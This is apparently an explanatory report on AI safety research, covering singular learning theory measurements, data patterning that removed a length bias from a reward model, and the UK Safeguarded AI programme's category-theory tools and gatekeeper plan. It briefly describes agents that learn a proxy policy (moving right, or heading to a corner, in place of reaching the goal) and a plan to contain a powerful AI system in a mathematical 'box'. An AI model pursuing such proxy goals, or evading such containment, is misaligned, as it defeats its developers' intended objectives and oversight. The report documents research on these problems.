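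Researchers cannot tell from a single number for the whole network which part has changed. George Wang, Hoogland and three colleagues therefore introduced a refined LLC, computed by varying only some of the weights, such as those of one attention head, and keeping the rest fixed. It distinguished heads with different roles in models whose mechanisms researchers already understood.

Cullen and colleagues found something similar in small networks that learn addition modulo p. Their LLC estimates tracked the onset of grokking, a sudden improvement on new data late in training. These studies mostly explain after the fact how networks learned, and they do not test a safety method.

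### Susceptibilities and influence functions

A susceptibility measures how some property of a network would respond to a slight change in the training data. The property could be the loss on a set of test questions, or how much the loss rises when one head's weights vary. Nobody has to retrain the network to estimate it. Researchers sample many settings near the trained weights, as they do for the LLC, and for each one record the property φ and the loss ℓ on one training example. The susceptibility of φ to that example is

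χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where L is the average training loss and Cov is the covariance over the samples.

If settings with an unusually low loss on the example also tend to have a low loss on the test questions, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. Giving the example more weight would shift probability towards settings that fit it, so the loss on the test questions would fall.

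Kreer and colleagues introduced Bayesian influence functions in 2025. These estimate how a single training example affects a model, using almost the same covariance but without L. Most earlier influence functions relied on the curvature of the loss at one setting of the weights.

Garrett Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the 3-million-weight transformer. One of the strongest patterns linked repeated phrases in the text to the heads of the induction circuit, which was already known from mechanistic interpretability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes that field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. It lists developmental interpretability, the approach behind the LLC studies, as one of six orientations in the field.

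Mechanistic interpretability usually starts from activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks them down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Susceptibilities instead describe how a network responds to changes in its data. The two methods find some of the same structure. According to Wang and Murfet, Andrew Gordon and colleagues found that half the groups they obtained from susceptibilities in a model with 14 million weights matched sparse-autoencoder features from a related model with 70 million.

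### Changing what a network learns

If susceptibilities predict how a network responds to a change in its data, the calculation can also run backwards, from a desired response to the data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each property and a column for each possible change to the data. A small change dh in the data should then change the properties by

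dμ = χ dh.

The pseudo-inverse of χ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a chosen dμ.

Wang and Murfet's first experiment targeted the induction circuit. They used susceptibilities to identify the words in the training text most closely linked to the circuit, then retrained the 3-million-parameter transformer with those words weighted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as heavily as usual. They trained four models at each weight. With a weight of 0, the circuit's characteristic heads hardly formed. With higher weights they formed earlier, and models at the highest weight often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

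The intervention worked as predicted, but this is not very surprising, because a model that isn't trained to predict repeated phrases is unlikely to learn to copy them. The method's contribution was to find the relevant words from measurements, without a person having to define a repeated phrase.

The second experiment is closer to an alignment problem. It used small transformers trained on the bracket task, where a nesting algorithm and a counting algorithm both fit the training data perfectly. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and identified two kinds of string that should affect the algorithms differently. They generated more strings of each kind, added them to the training data, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. To see which algorithm each network had learned, they tested it on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets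 but wrong nesting, which only the nesting algorithm rejects.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the test strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings are correct except for a surplus pair of closing brackets at the end. Adding these strings raised the LLC of the nesting algorithm and barely changed the LLC of the counting algorithm, as predicted. All 100 networks learned to count.

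The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting algorithm. Instead they lowered the LLC of both algorithms. The drop was larger for nesting, which still favoured nesting, so the networks changed in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear formula to hold.

The experiment shows that developers can influence how a network treats unfamiliar inputs without showing it any examples on which the two algorithms disagree. But eliminating the nesting algorithm was much easier than producing it. Even with the most favourable data, average accuracy was only about one half.

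### An agent that learns in stages

AI developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions determine what data it sees. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free energy formula to this case by replacing the training loss with regret, measured here against the best possible policy. The proof assumes that no single episode can earn more than the best average return achievable from its starting point, which holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy.

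Under the formula, a Bayesian learner switches from simple policies to more complex ones as it gets more data. Elliott and colleagues therefore predicted that an agent trained by gradient descent would also improve in sudden steps, and that its LLC would rise at each step. They tested this on a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, that controls a mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest.

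| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate in 25 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is | 329 |

The prediction held, although Elliott and colleagues had chosen the settings that most often produced two transitions. The estimate also fell gradually during the third phase while the policy hardly changed, so it reflected a change in the network that was not visible in the mouse's behaviour.

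This is a toy version of the failure in which an agent learned to move right instead of collecting a coin. If training had stopped in the second phase, the mouse would have gone to the corner and often missed the cheese. According to the theory, the simpler policy can be the preferred one at that stage, rather than a half-finished version of the right one. For example, if the two policies differed in regret by 0.05 per episode, the estimates above imply that a Bayesian learner would prefer the corner policy for roughly the first 43,000 episodes. That figure does not apply to gradient descent, because nobody has worked out how progress in gradient descent corresponds to a number of episodes in the Bayesian formula.

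### Compression in the Pythia models

Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers released checkpoints, or copies saved throughout training. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), by Einar Urdshals, Edmund Lau, Hoogland, Murfet and a colleague, compared the models' LLC estimates with how far their weights could be compressed, for instance by rounding them to fewer digits. A low LLC means that many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well, so coarse rounding should do little harm and the model should be easier to compress.

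Urdshals and his co-authors proved a version of this for an idealised code, whose length depends on the LLC. In their experiments, LLC estimates correlated closely with compressibility, and in some cases the relationship was linear. Researchers have applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The correlation with compressibility supports the LLC as a measure of complexity in real language models, but it has no direct bearing on safety. It also leaves open whether an ordinary measure of curvature would have predicted compressibility equally well.

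### An independent test on Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), Ji, Wang and Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether the components of a language model that matter most for a task are also the ones whose weights are most tightly constrained. If they are, researchers could measure the loss landscape to find where and when an ability develops, without having to work out the mechanism by hand.

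The experiment used Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers with eight attention heads and one MLP each, or 144 components in total. The task was to predict closing brackets in nested strings with up to four kinds of bracket. The model ranks the correct closing bracket first only 59.5% of the time, but 77% of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point. When restricted to the four closing brackets, it is right 86% of the time.

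Ji and colleagues first identified the circuit for this task by intervening on the network, without using measurements of the loss landscape. They assigned roles to 26 components in five stages, from reading the brackets to choosing an answer. To check the result, they removed the part of the components' output that appeared to record the open brackets, and accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 60%.

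They then took two measurements of every component at all 154 checkpoints:

- Causal effect: how much the model's predictions change when the component's output is set to zero.
- Fisher trace: how quickly the predictions change when the component's weights move slightly in random directions.

For small movements, the change in the predictions grows with the square of the distance, like the height of a parabola. The Fisher information matrix measures how steep the parabola is in each direction, and its trace is the total over all directions. Researchers used this ordinary measure of curvature to judge the importance of weights long before they applied the LLC to neural networks.

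Changes in the two measurements from one checkpoint to the next were correlated. The median partial rank correlation over the 144 components was 0.51, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components, and only slightly higher for the 26 circuit components (0.56) than for the others (0.49).

Most of this correlation comes from a trend shared across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own causal effect with the median for all components, the correlation was still 0.50. It was 0.26 when they used the causal effect of another component chosen at random. Most components (82%) did show some association of their own beyond that found in these random pairings, but the Fisher trace is much better at showing when the whole model is changing than which component is responsible.

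Ji and colleagues also used a measurement specific to each component. They scaled the component's output up or down slightly and recorded how sharply the predictions changed. This measurement had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in causal effect, but only 0.12 when they used the median for the model instead. After they controlled for this measurement, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with those changes. The close match is not surprising, because measuring causal effect by setting an output to zero is nearly the same intervention as scaling it slightly, only stronger.

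At the final checkpoint, estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) ranked the components much as their causal effects did, with a correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. These figures come from measuring movements in each weight relative to its typical size. With the same absolute scale for every weight, the first correlation was 0.86 and the one for brackets in natural text was 0.56.

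Ji and colleagues say the study's main limits are that it used one model, one artificial task and one batch of inputs, though a second batch gave similar results for a subset of 33 components. They tested whether two kinds of measurement correspond and didn't use either to change the model.

### What the coefficient adds to curvature

The LLC matters most where the loss isn't shaped like a parabola, so an obvious test is whether it contains information that the curvature does not. If the loss is exactly quadratic, with curvatures μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the estimate for a component is

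½ Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ).

The number s grows when the sampler is allowed to move further from the trained weights or penalises high loss more strongly. For small s, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, which is the Fisher trace. For large s, every direction with noticeable curvature adds about one half, so the estimate counts constrained directions. A component with a single direction of curvature 100 therefore has a higher estimate than one with ten directions of curvature 1 when s is small, but a lower estimate when s is large.

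| s | Estimate for the component with one steep direction | Estimate for the component with ten gentle directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The choice of s reverses the ranking, so two researchers with different sampling settings could disagree about which component is more complex.

Ji and colleagues found that this formula accounted almost entirely for the LLC estimates in Pythia-1B when they considered only movements that left the predictions almost unchanged. At the final checkpoint, the components had nearly the same ranking by LLC estimate as by Fisher trace, with a correlation of 0.997. The first correction for a non-quadratic loss was typically about 0.03% of the estimate, even at a large s.

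The count of constrained directions did not stabilise either. It kept growing, by a factor of about 16 as s rose from 10,000 to 1,000,000, because the model has directions with every degree of curvature and no clear gap between constrained and free ones. Changes in the count also barely tracked changes in causal effect for components inside the circuit, where the correlation was 0.09, compared with 0.47 for components outside it.

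A component can have more influence on a model's output without having a higher local learning coefficient (LLC). Suppose a component adds kθ to the output, where k is fixed and the trained value of θ is 1. The data constrain one direction, so the LLC is ½ for any nonzero k, but setting θ to zero changes the output by k, which can be small or large. According to Ji and colleagues, circuit components gained influence in the same way, as their effect grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained.

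Defenders of the LLC could reply that a test allowing only small movements will favour curvature, because any smooth function looks like a parabola up close. When Ji and colleagues allowed larger movements, the estimates for some MLPs rose as much as 44% above the quadratic formula, but by then the sampler had reached weights that noticeably changed the model's predictions. For attention heads, where the predictions stayed the same, the estimates were between 2% and 11% above the formula. So the extra information in the MLP estimates appears mainly at distances where the model's predictions have changed.

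### A sampler that moves too far

The standard LLC estimator adds random noise to the weights and counters it with a pull towards their trained values. Ji and colleagues found that this pull is far too weak in Pythia-1B. With a step size of 0.00001, the noise from 160 steps moves a weight by about 0.04, roughly three times the size of a typical weight. They tried four combinations of standard settings, with 48 runs each, and every run ended at weights that gave noticeably different predictions from the trained model's.

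Most of the resulting estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. The estimator assumes that the network starts at a minimum of the loss, but Pythia-1B was trained on general text, not just on brackets. The sampler therefore found weights that predicted the brackets better than the trained weights. Ji and colleagues avoided this in their own measurements by comparing the sampled weights' predictions with those of the trained model, which makes the trained weights a minimum by definition.

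They had also run the sampler on every component at every checkpoint, with settings that gave the loss even less influence. When they let all the final model's weights move under these settings, the average loss rose from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 that uniform guessing over the model's vocabulary would give. A stronger pull does not solve the problem, because a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions makes the loss irrelevant to where the sampler goes.

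The estimates from this sampler were correlated with how well the network represented the distance to the last open bracket (partial correlation 0.46), so they were not pure noise. None of the more careful measurements tracked this. But the correlation for changes between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, and Watanabe's theorems do not explain what such an estimate measures. The fault may not affect the earlier studies to the same degree, since those used smaller models or other data and settings. But because of it, anyone who reports an LLC for part of a large model should also report how far the sampler moved the weights and how this changed the predictions.

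### Removing a style bias from a reward model

The largest experiment applies patterning to a practical problem. To train an assistant on human preferences, developers first train a reward model to score answers, using pairs in which people or other models have chosen the better one. The chosen answer is the longer one in 56–63% of pairs in open datasets, and reward models exaggerate this tendency. The assistant then learns to write long, heavily formatted answers because they score well.

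Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove this bias from a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a set of paired answers in several styles. The correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted in the Easy pairs, the wrong answer is in the Hard pairs, and both answers have the same style in the Normal pairs. They estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on the three groups. They then calculated weights for the training pairs that should raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones, and retrained the model.

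The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of reward models.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Weighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Weighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones, as would be expected if a model stopped relying on style but became no better at judging content. These are averages, and the changes differed greatly between subjects.

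| Subject | Easy, before | Hard, before | Easy, after | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 29.9 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 | 29.1 | 73.2 | 29.4 |
| Safe requests that the model should answer | 96.3 | 74.9 | 52.2 | 89.1 |

The bias disappeared for chat and did not change for code. For safe requests it reversed, and the model came to favour the shorter answer.

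Wang and colleagues traced most of that failure to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, and had swapped the chosen and rejected answers in more than a quarter of them. When they reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the accuracy loss on Easy pairs for safe requests shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on Hard pairs remained. Setting separate targets for each subject, 15 in all, also prevented the failure but reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 more.

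As a control, Wang and colleagues calculated weights from answer length alone. This made the model more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones and reduced its performance on RewardBench 2 much more, so the susceptibilities contained more than a preference for brevity. Neither benchmark is an untouched test, because RM-Bench defined the targets and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The results also cover only the reward model's choices between answers, not the behaviour of an assistant trained with it.

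Of the experiments with these methods, this one is the most clearly relevant to safety, because developers use reward models to help align assistants. A preference for long answers is a mild fault, but Wang and colleagues argue that developers who cannot correct it have little reason to expect to control more serious behaviour.

Mechanistic interpretability offers a method for the same problem that needs less computing. SteerRM, by Sun and colleagues, uses sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to formatting and suppresses them while the reward model runs. In its main tests, the largest gain on Hard pairs was 10.3 points, with a loss of 5.5 points on Easy ones. The gain on Hard pairs reached 13.2 points when the features came from RM-Bench itself. These figures are for other reward models, so the comparison is rough. SteerRM needs no retraining, whereas the susceptibilities took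 about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips.

Reusing the weights spreads that computation over several models, since no new susceptibilities are needed. The reused weights raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 16.0 points in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they raised it by only 2.8 points, compared with 9.2 for SteerRM on a reward model built on the same base.

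Singular learning theory played a limited part in this success. The calculation uses benchmark losses, not the LLC. Elliott and Murfet used the theory to prove that the susceptibility estimates become accurate in a certain limit, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theory gives little control over the sampler they used in practice. They also changed the data far more than the linear formula allows, and they describe the success at that strength as an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the theory. They measured the gains on Hard pairs by retraining the model and testing it, so those gains stand even if the sampler was inaccurate.

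## Category theory and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The British programme Safeguarded AI treats the AI system as a closed box and checks its outputs, whereas researchers who use singular learning theory look inside trained networks. The programme's designers chose category theory as a language because they wanted to check systems, such as power grids, whose parts engineers model in very different ways.

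### A heater and a room

Suppose an engineer models a heater that warms a room. The heater takes a dial setting a and produces heat x. The room takes the heat and responds with a temperature y. All three numbers are differences from their normal values, and time is in hours.

- Heater: dx/dt = 2a − x
- Room: dy/dt = 3x − y

If the dial stays at 1, the heat settles at 2 and the temperature at 6.

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. In this example, the objects are kinds of signal (dial setting, heat and temperature) and the arrows are components that turn one kind into another. Two arrows combine if one ends where the other begins, so the heater and the room together form an arrow from dial settings to temperatures. Three arrows in a row give the same result whichever adjacent pair is combined first. Every object also has an identity arrow that changes nothing, which here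 is a plain wire.

A string diagram is a drawing of such a combination, with a box for each arrow and a line for each object. The line between the heater's box and the room's box stands for heat. Boxes with no line between them stand for components that run side by side without affecting each other.

A functor is a map from one category to another for which translating the parts and then combining them gives the same result as combining them and then translating the whole. For example, a functor might replace each component with its steady-state response. The heater becomes "multiply by 2", the room becomes "multiply by 3", and the two together become "multiply by 6", which agrees with the equations.

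Compositionality demands this kind of agreement, in which the behaviour of the whole equals the composite of the behaviours of its parts.

### When the parts are not enough

Suppose somebody miswires a thermostat so that the room's temperature sets the dial, and the heating goes up as the room gets warmer. Any small disturbance then roughly quadruples every hour, even though the heater and the room would each settle down on their own. An engineer who used only the steady-state responses would conclude that the room stays at its normal temperature, because in a steady state the deviation from normal would have to equal six times itself, which is only possible if it is zero. Steady-state responses are compositional for components in a row, but for a loop they leave out what the engineer most needs to know, which is whether it settles down at all.

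In other cases, a method finds only some of the whole system's behaviours. Suppose two railway companies share the stations P, Q and R. The first company runs trains from A to P and from Q to R, and the second runs trains from P to Q and from R to B. A passenger can travel from A to B by changing companies three times. A planner who only joins one journey on the first company's trains to one on the second's will not find this route.

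In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) acknowledge that a system's behaviour does not always follow from that of its parts. They suggest deriving as much as possible from the parts and then studying the difference.

### The double operadic theory of systems

In *Category-theoretic systems theory*, the philosopher Corfield (2025) placed Libkind and Myers's theory at the centre of Safeguarded AI's approach. Their theory is a general framework for building systems out of smaller ones, whether these are differential equations, automata or diagrams.

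Many earlier theories treated a system as an arrow from its input to its output, as in the example above. Libkind and Myers instead separate a system from its interface, which is everything the outside world can see of it or do to it. The heater's interface is a dial setting coming in and heat going out. The wiring is also a separate object, which takes the interfaces of the parts to the interface of the whole.

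For systems with inputs and outputs, the wiring can be a lens, which is a pair of functions. One function determines the output of the whole from the outputs of the parts. The other determines the input of each part from those outputs and the outside input. When the heater and the room are in a row, the functions are

(heat, temperature) ↦ temperature

(heat, temperature, dial) ↦ (dial for the heater, heat for the room).

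In the faulty loop, the components are the same, but the lens's second function sends the heater the temperature instead of an outside dial setting. The framework also covers systems that combine in other ways, such as diagrams that join at shared parts, as the two railway maps do, and sets of equations that join by sharing variables.

An operad is a mathematical structure that describes ways, such as wiring patterns, of combining several things into one. The theory is "double" because it also includes maps between systems. Suppose a more detailed model gives each half of the room its own temperature, and each temperature follows the room's equation. Their average then follows the same equation, so averaging is a map from the detailed model to the simple one. Libkind and Myers also count trajectories and steady states as maps.

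A double category has two kinds of arrows, here the wirings and the maps, and records which of them are compatible. If every part has a simplified version and the simplifications match on the signals carried by the wires, then wiring up the simple parts gives a simplified version of the whole. An engineer can prove something about the simple version and transfer the result to the detailed one, but the result covers only what the map preserves. For example, a proof that the average temperature of a room stays below 25 degrees does not rule out 30 degrees in one half of it.

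### Combining proofs about the parts

A component is usually safe only under certain conditions. In 1985 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli therefore proposed that each component should come with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. For the heater, if the dial stays between 0 and 1 and the heat starts between 0 and 2, the heat stays between 0 and 2. For the room, if the heat stays in that range and the temperature starts between 0 and 6, the temperature stays between 0 and 6. The heater's guarantee is the same as the room's assumption about its input, so the two claims combine into one about the dial and the temperature.

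Capucci and Myers observed in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) that such claims have the same form as the machines they describe. A machine takes a state and an input to a new state, and its safety proof takes "the state is safe" and "the input is permitted" to "the new state is safe". A machine with a proof is thus an ordinary machine in another category, where every set comes with a marked subset of acceptable elements. The rule for wiring machines together then also combines their proofs, provided that the wiring has its own proof that the parts' guarantees and the assumption about the outside input together imply every part's assumption.

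Capucci and Myers extended this idea to stability. A system is input-to-state stable if limited disturbances push it only a limited distance from equilibrium and it returns when they stop. One can prove this without solving the system's equations by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else. This quantity must tend to fall over time, though the input may raise it by a limited amount.

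For the heater, x² works. Its rate of change is

2x(2a − x) = 4ax − 2x² ≤ 4a² − x²,

because 4ax is never more than 4a² + x². In the same way, the rate of change of y² for the room is at most 9x² − y².

Adding the two functions does not give a proof for the whole system. The rate of change of x² + y² is at most 4a² + 8x² − y², and the 8x² term could make the sum grow even if the dial is at zero. The heater's heat disturbs the room, and the heater's own tendency to settle is too weak to offset this.

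The remedy is to give the heater's function more weight. With 18x² + y², the rate of change is at most

72a² − 18x² + 9x² − y² = 72a² − 9x² − y² ≤ 72a² − ½(18x² + y²).

The room's disturbance now uses up half of the heater's decline. Capucci and Myers call the amount used up the slack. The proof carries over if enough of the decline is left, as it is here, so the combined system is stable.

In the faulty loop, the room also disturbs the heater. The weight w in the combined function wx² + y² must then be above 9 to offset the heater's effect on the room and below ¼ to offset the room's effect on the heater, so no weight works. If the heater responds to the dial only a tenth as strongly, the upper limit rises to 25.

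| Wiring | Heater's equation | Weights that prove stability |
|---|---|---|
| In a row | dx/dt = 2a − x | Any above 9 |
| Loop | dx/dt = 2a − x | None |
| Loop | dx/dt = 0.2a − x | Between 9 and 25 |

In this example, the method fails only when the system is unstable. In general, though, a failed search for a Lyapunov function doesn't prove instability, because other functions for the parts might have worked.

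Control theorists already knew that stable systems connected in series form a stable system. Capucci and Myers, who cite Eduardo Sontag for this result, add an account in which the same algebra covers stability, ordinary automata and decision processes with random events. So far, their account applies only to claims that a system stays within safe states or close to equilibrium, and they leave practical software for checking real models to future work.

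### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple and colleagues described the general approach behind Safeguarded AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components:

- World model: a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave. It need not be complete, but it should include every future effect that bears on safety.
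- Safety specification: a property that the system must have.
- Verifier: a procedure that provides a proof, or a comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

ARIA backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The original plan was to keep a powerful AI system contained and have it design special-purpose systems, such as a controller for an electricity grid, along with evidence that they were safe. A "gatekeeper" would release only designs that passed a safety check. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), the mathematician John Baez compares this to a mathematical box for a powerful genie. His work on combining systems influenced Myers's theory, but he chose not to join the programme.

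Dalrymple intended the box for what he called "the critical period in the middle", when AI systems would be too dangerous to connect to the internet but not yet too intelligent to contain.

The programme had three strands. Mathematicians and programmers would build the tools for writing models and checking proofs. A machine-learning team would develop AI systems that could use those tools, and other teams would try the results in areas such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a single large award would fund the machine-learning work. ARIA later set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to do this work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

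### The pivot

ARIA stopped the machine-learning competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that the most capable AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities that ARIA was about to pay a team to develop, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer then suggested stopping the competition immediately.

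The category theorists' work changed as well. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog, describes a meeting of 60 people in Edinburgh that month. Many teams had been designing formalisms for Myers to integrate, but Baez writes that all but a few had now been cut off from the main project and could do whatever they wanted. The three remaining parts were a "categorical core" for programming with concepts from category theory, the double operadic theory, and some example applications.

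Baez was reporting from outside and apologised for possible errors. The change appears less drastic in ARIA's records, at least in funding. ARIA stated on its *Safeguarded AI* page in 2026 that the contracts, funding and objectives of the tooling teams had not changed. Its August 2026 list of 22 theory projects marks 15 as active and seven as closed, including Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety. The list does not show whether the closed projects were cut or had finished. The two accounts can both be true if most teams kept their grants but no longer had to contribute to a common system.

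ARIA then changed the applications strand too, completing its first round of projects on physical systems but dropping the planned second round. One first-round team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA said it dropped the second round because AI progress had falsified a hypothesis behind the original plan, that companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available. The hypothesis mattered because a gatekeeper can't protect people from AI systems that are used without it.

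Nora Ammann, who had helped to run Safeguarded AI since before it began, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with computer security.

| Strand | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
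|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Wider aims, with more money |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled, with the money moved to tooling |
| Applications | AI-designed systems for energy, clinical trials and other physical operations | A £20 million call for verified security software |

Ammann continued to bet on category theory. The tooling teams want one modelling language that can host all the others, because graphs, circuits, automata and program code can all be treated as diagrams in the categorical sense. The language should handle continuous and discrete systems, and both ordinary probabilities and the uncertainty that credal sets describe. Their most ambitious aim is a successor to the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and most business databases still use. The main users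 would be AI agents, which would store models and proofs in a shared database. The database would accept a theorem only if a proof checker had accepted its proof.

### What the programme has produced

Baez says that Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were supposed to finish a 300-page account of the whole framework by September 2026. ARIA has long said that it intended the theory teams to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. No such document seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The theory is available in separate papers, including the two on systems and stability.

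The most developed software is CatColab, a website where people build models together. Evan Patterson of the Topos Institute, a research organisation for applied category theory, announced it in October 2024. Baez reports that ARIA largely funds the institute's British branch, which demonstrated CatColab at a programme meeting in 2025.

A CatColab user chooses a modelling language, such as Petri nets, which represent processes that turn some things into others. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) allowed notebooks to contain other notebooks, and *CatColab v0.5* (2026) let users combine Petri nets. By June, *CatColab v0.6* (2026) let users combine models in every language on the site by identifying their shared variables.

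In one of the institute's examples, a small diagram represents a predator and its prey. A user makes two copies, one for rabbits eating grass and one for foxes eating rabbits. The user then identifies the predator in the first copy with the prey in the second, since both are rabbits, and this produces a model of all three species. The software also draws a summary of how the copies fit together.

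Version 0.6 also lets users write systems of differential equations whose right-hand sides are polynomials, combine them and simulate the result. A user could model the heater and the room as separate systems of this kind, join them at the variable for heat and watch the temperature settle. They could also simulate the faulty loop and watch the temperature run away.

The new features in CatColab 0.6 are for modelling and simulation, not for proving that a system is safe. A simulation follows only one starting point and one choice of inputs, whereas a Lyapunov function covers all of them. The release also connects CatColab to a larger collection of scientific software in the programming language Julia, but so far only a proof-of-concept analysis uses this connection. Agent-based models and equations for quantities that vary across space are still to come.

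CatColab is working software, which is level 3 on the scale of uptake. It shows that category theory can organise a usable modelling tool. The Safeguarded AI programme has not yet demonstrated the step that would matter most for AI safety, in which an AI system designs something consequential and the new tools verify the design against a compositional world model.

### Harm is hard to specify

A proof covers only what the specification mentions. A certificate that the heater keeps the room below a certain temperature gives no protection against carbon monoxide. For an AI system that acts in the world at large, somebody would have to describe every kind of serious harm mathematically, and nobody knows how to do that. The world model is also hard to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research direction but notes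 that suitable models "remain challenging to construct".

Supporters reply that narrow systems need only narrow specifications. Ammann also proposes limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. This removes the need to guarantee that harm never occurs, but somebody still has to define the harmful outcomes. To help with this, some teams in the programme study how people can inspect specifications that AI systems helped to write, and others study how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

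The problem is easier in computer security. ARIA argues in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that an attacker who can only send data to a program must find some input that makes it misbehave. If engineers specify the permitted behaviour and prove that the program never departs from it, no such input exists. Dalrymple's preferred first project was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

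Even here, ARIA accepts that a specification may be incomplete or that the threat model may omit a real line of attack, so it plans to fund attackers as well as defenders. Three to six teams will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent team to try to break it, and one to review the results. ARIA also estimates that attacks on code alone cause only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Most of the rest involves people, as in phishing, or compromised suppliers.

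The move to security mostly avoids the problem of specifying harm. Success with a firewall would be valuable, but it would give little reason to think that anyone could write a specification for an AI system with broad freedom to act.

### Ordinary verification may be enough

Engineers were proving software correct long before Safeguarded AI, mostly without category theory. Examples include seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

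The main obstacle to formal verification was labour. Verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years. AI systems can now do much of this work. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models were given 12,504 specifications and had to write a program for each and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. AI agents have since written most of the Lean proofs about cooperating programs. If existing tools and better AI models are enough, a new mathematical foundation may be unnecessary.

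The reply is that existing tools are strongest for conventional software. A power grid combines software with continuous physics, random demand and perhaps a neural network as a controller. Engineers have methods for each of these, but no common language in which a proof about one part can be used in a proof about another. Baez suggests that software based on general mathematics is also more flexible and easier to verify. Capucci, who works on the programme, describes the project as "next-gen control theory". In the discussion under Baez's post, he writes that much of it combines things that already exist, and that the innovation is mostly in doing all of it at once.

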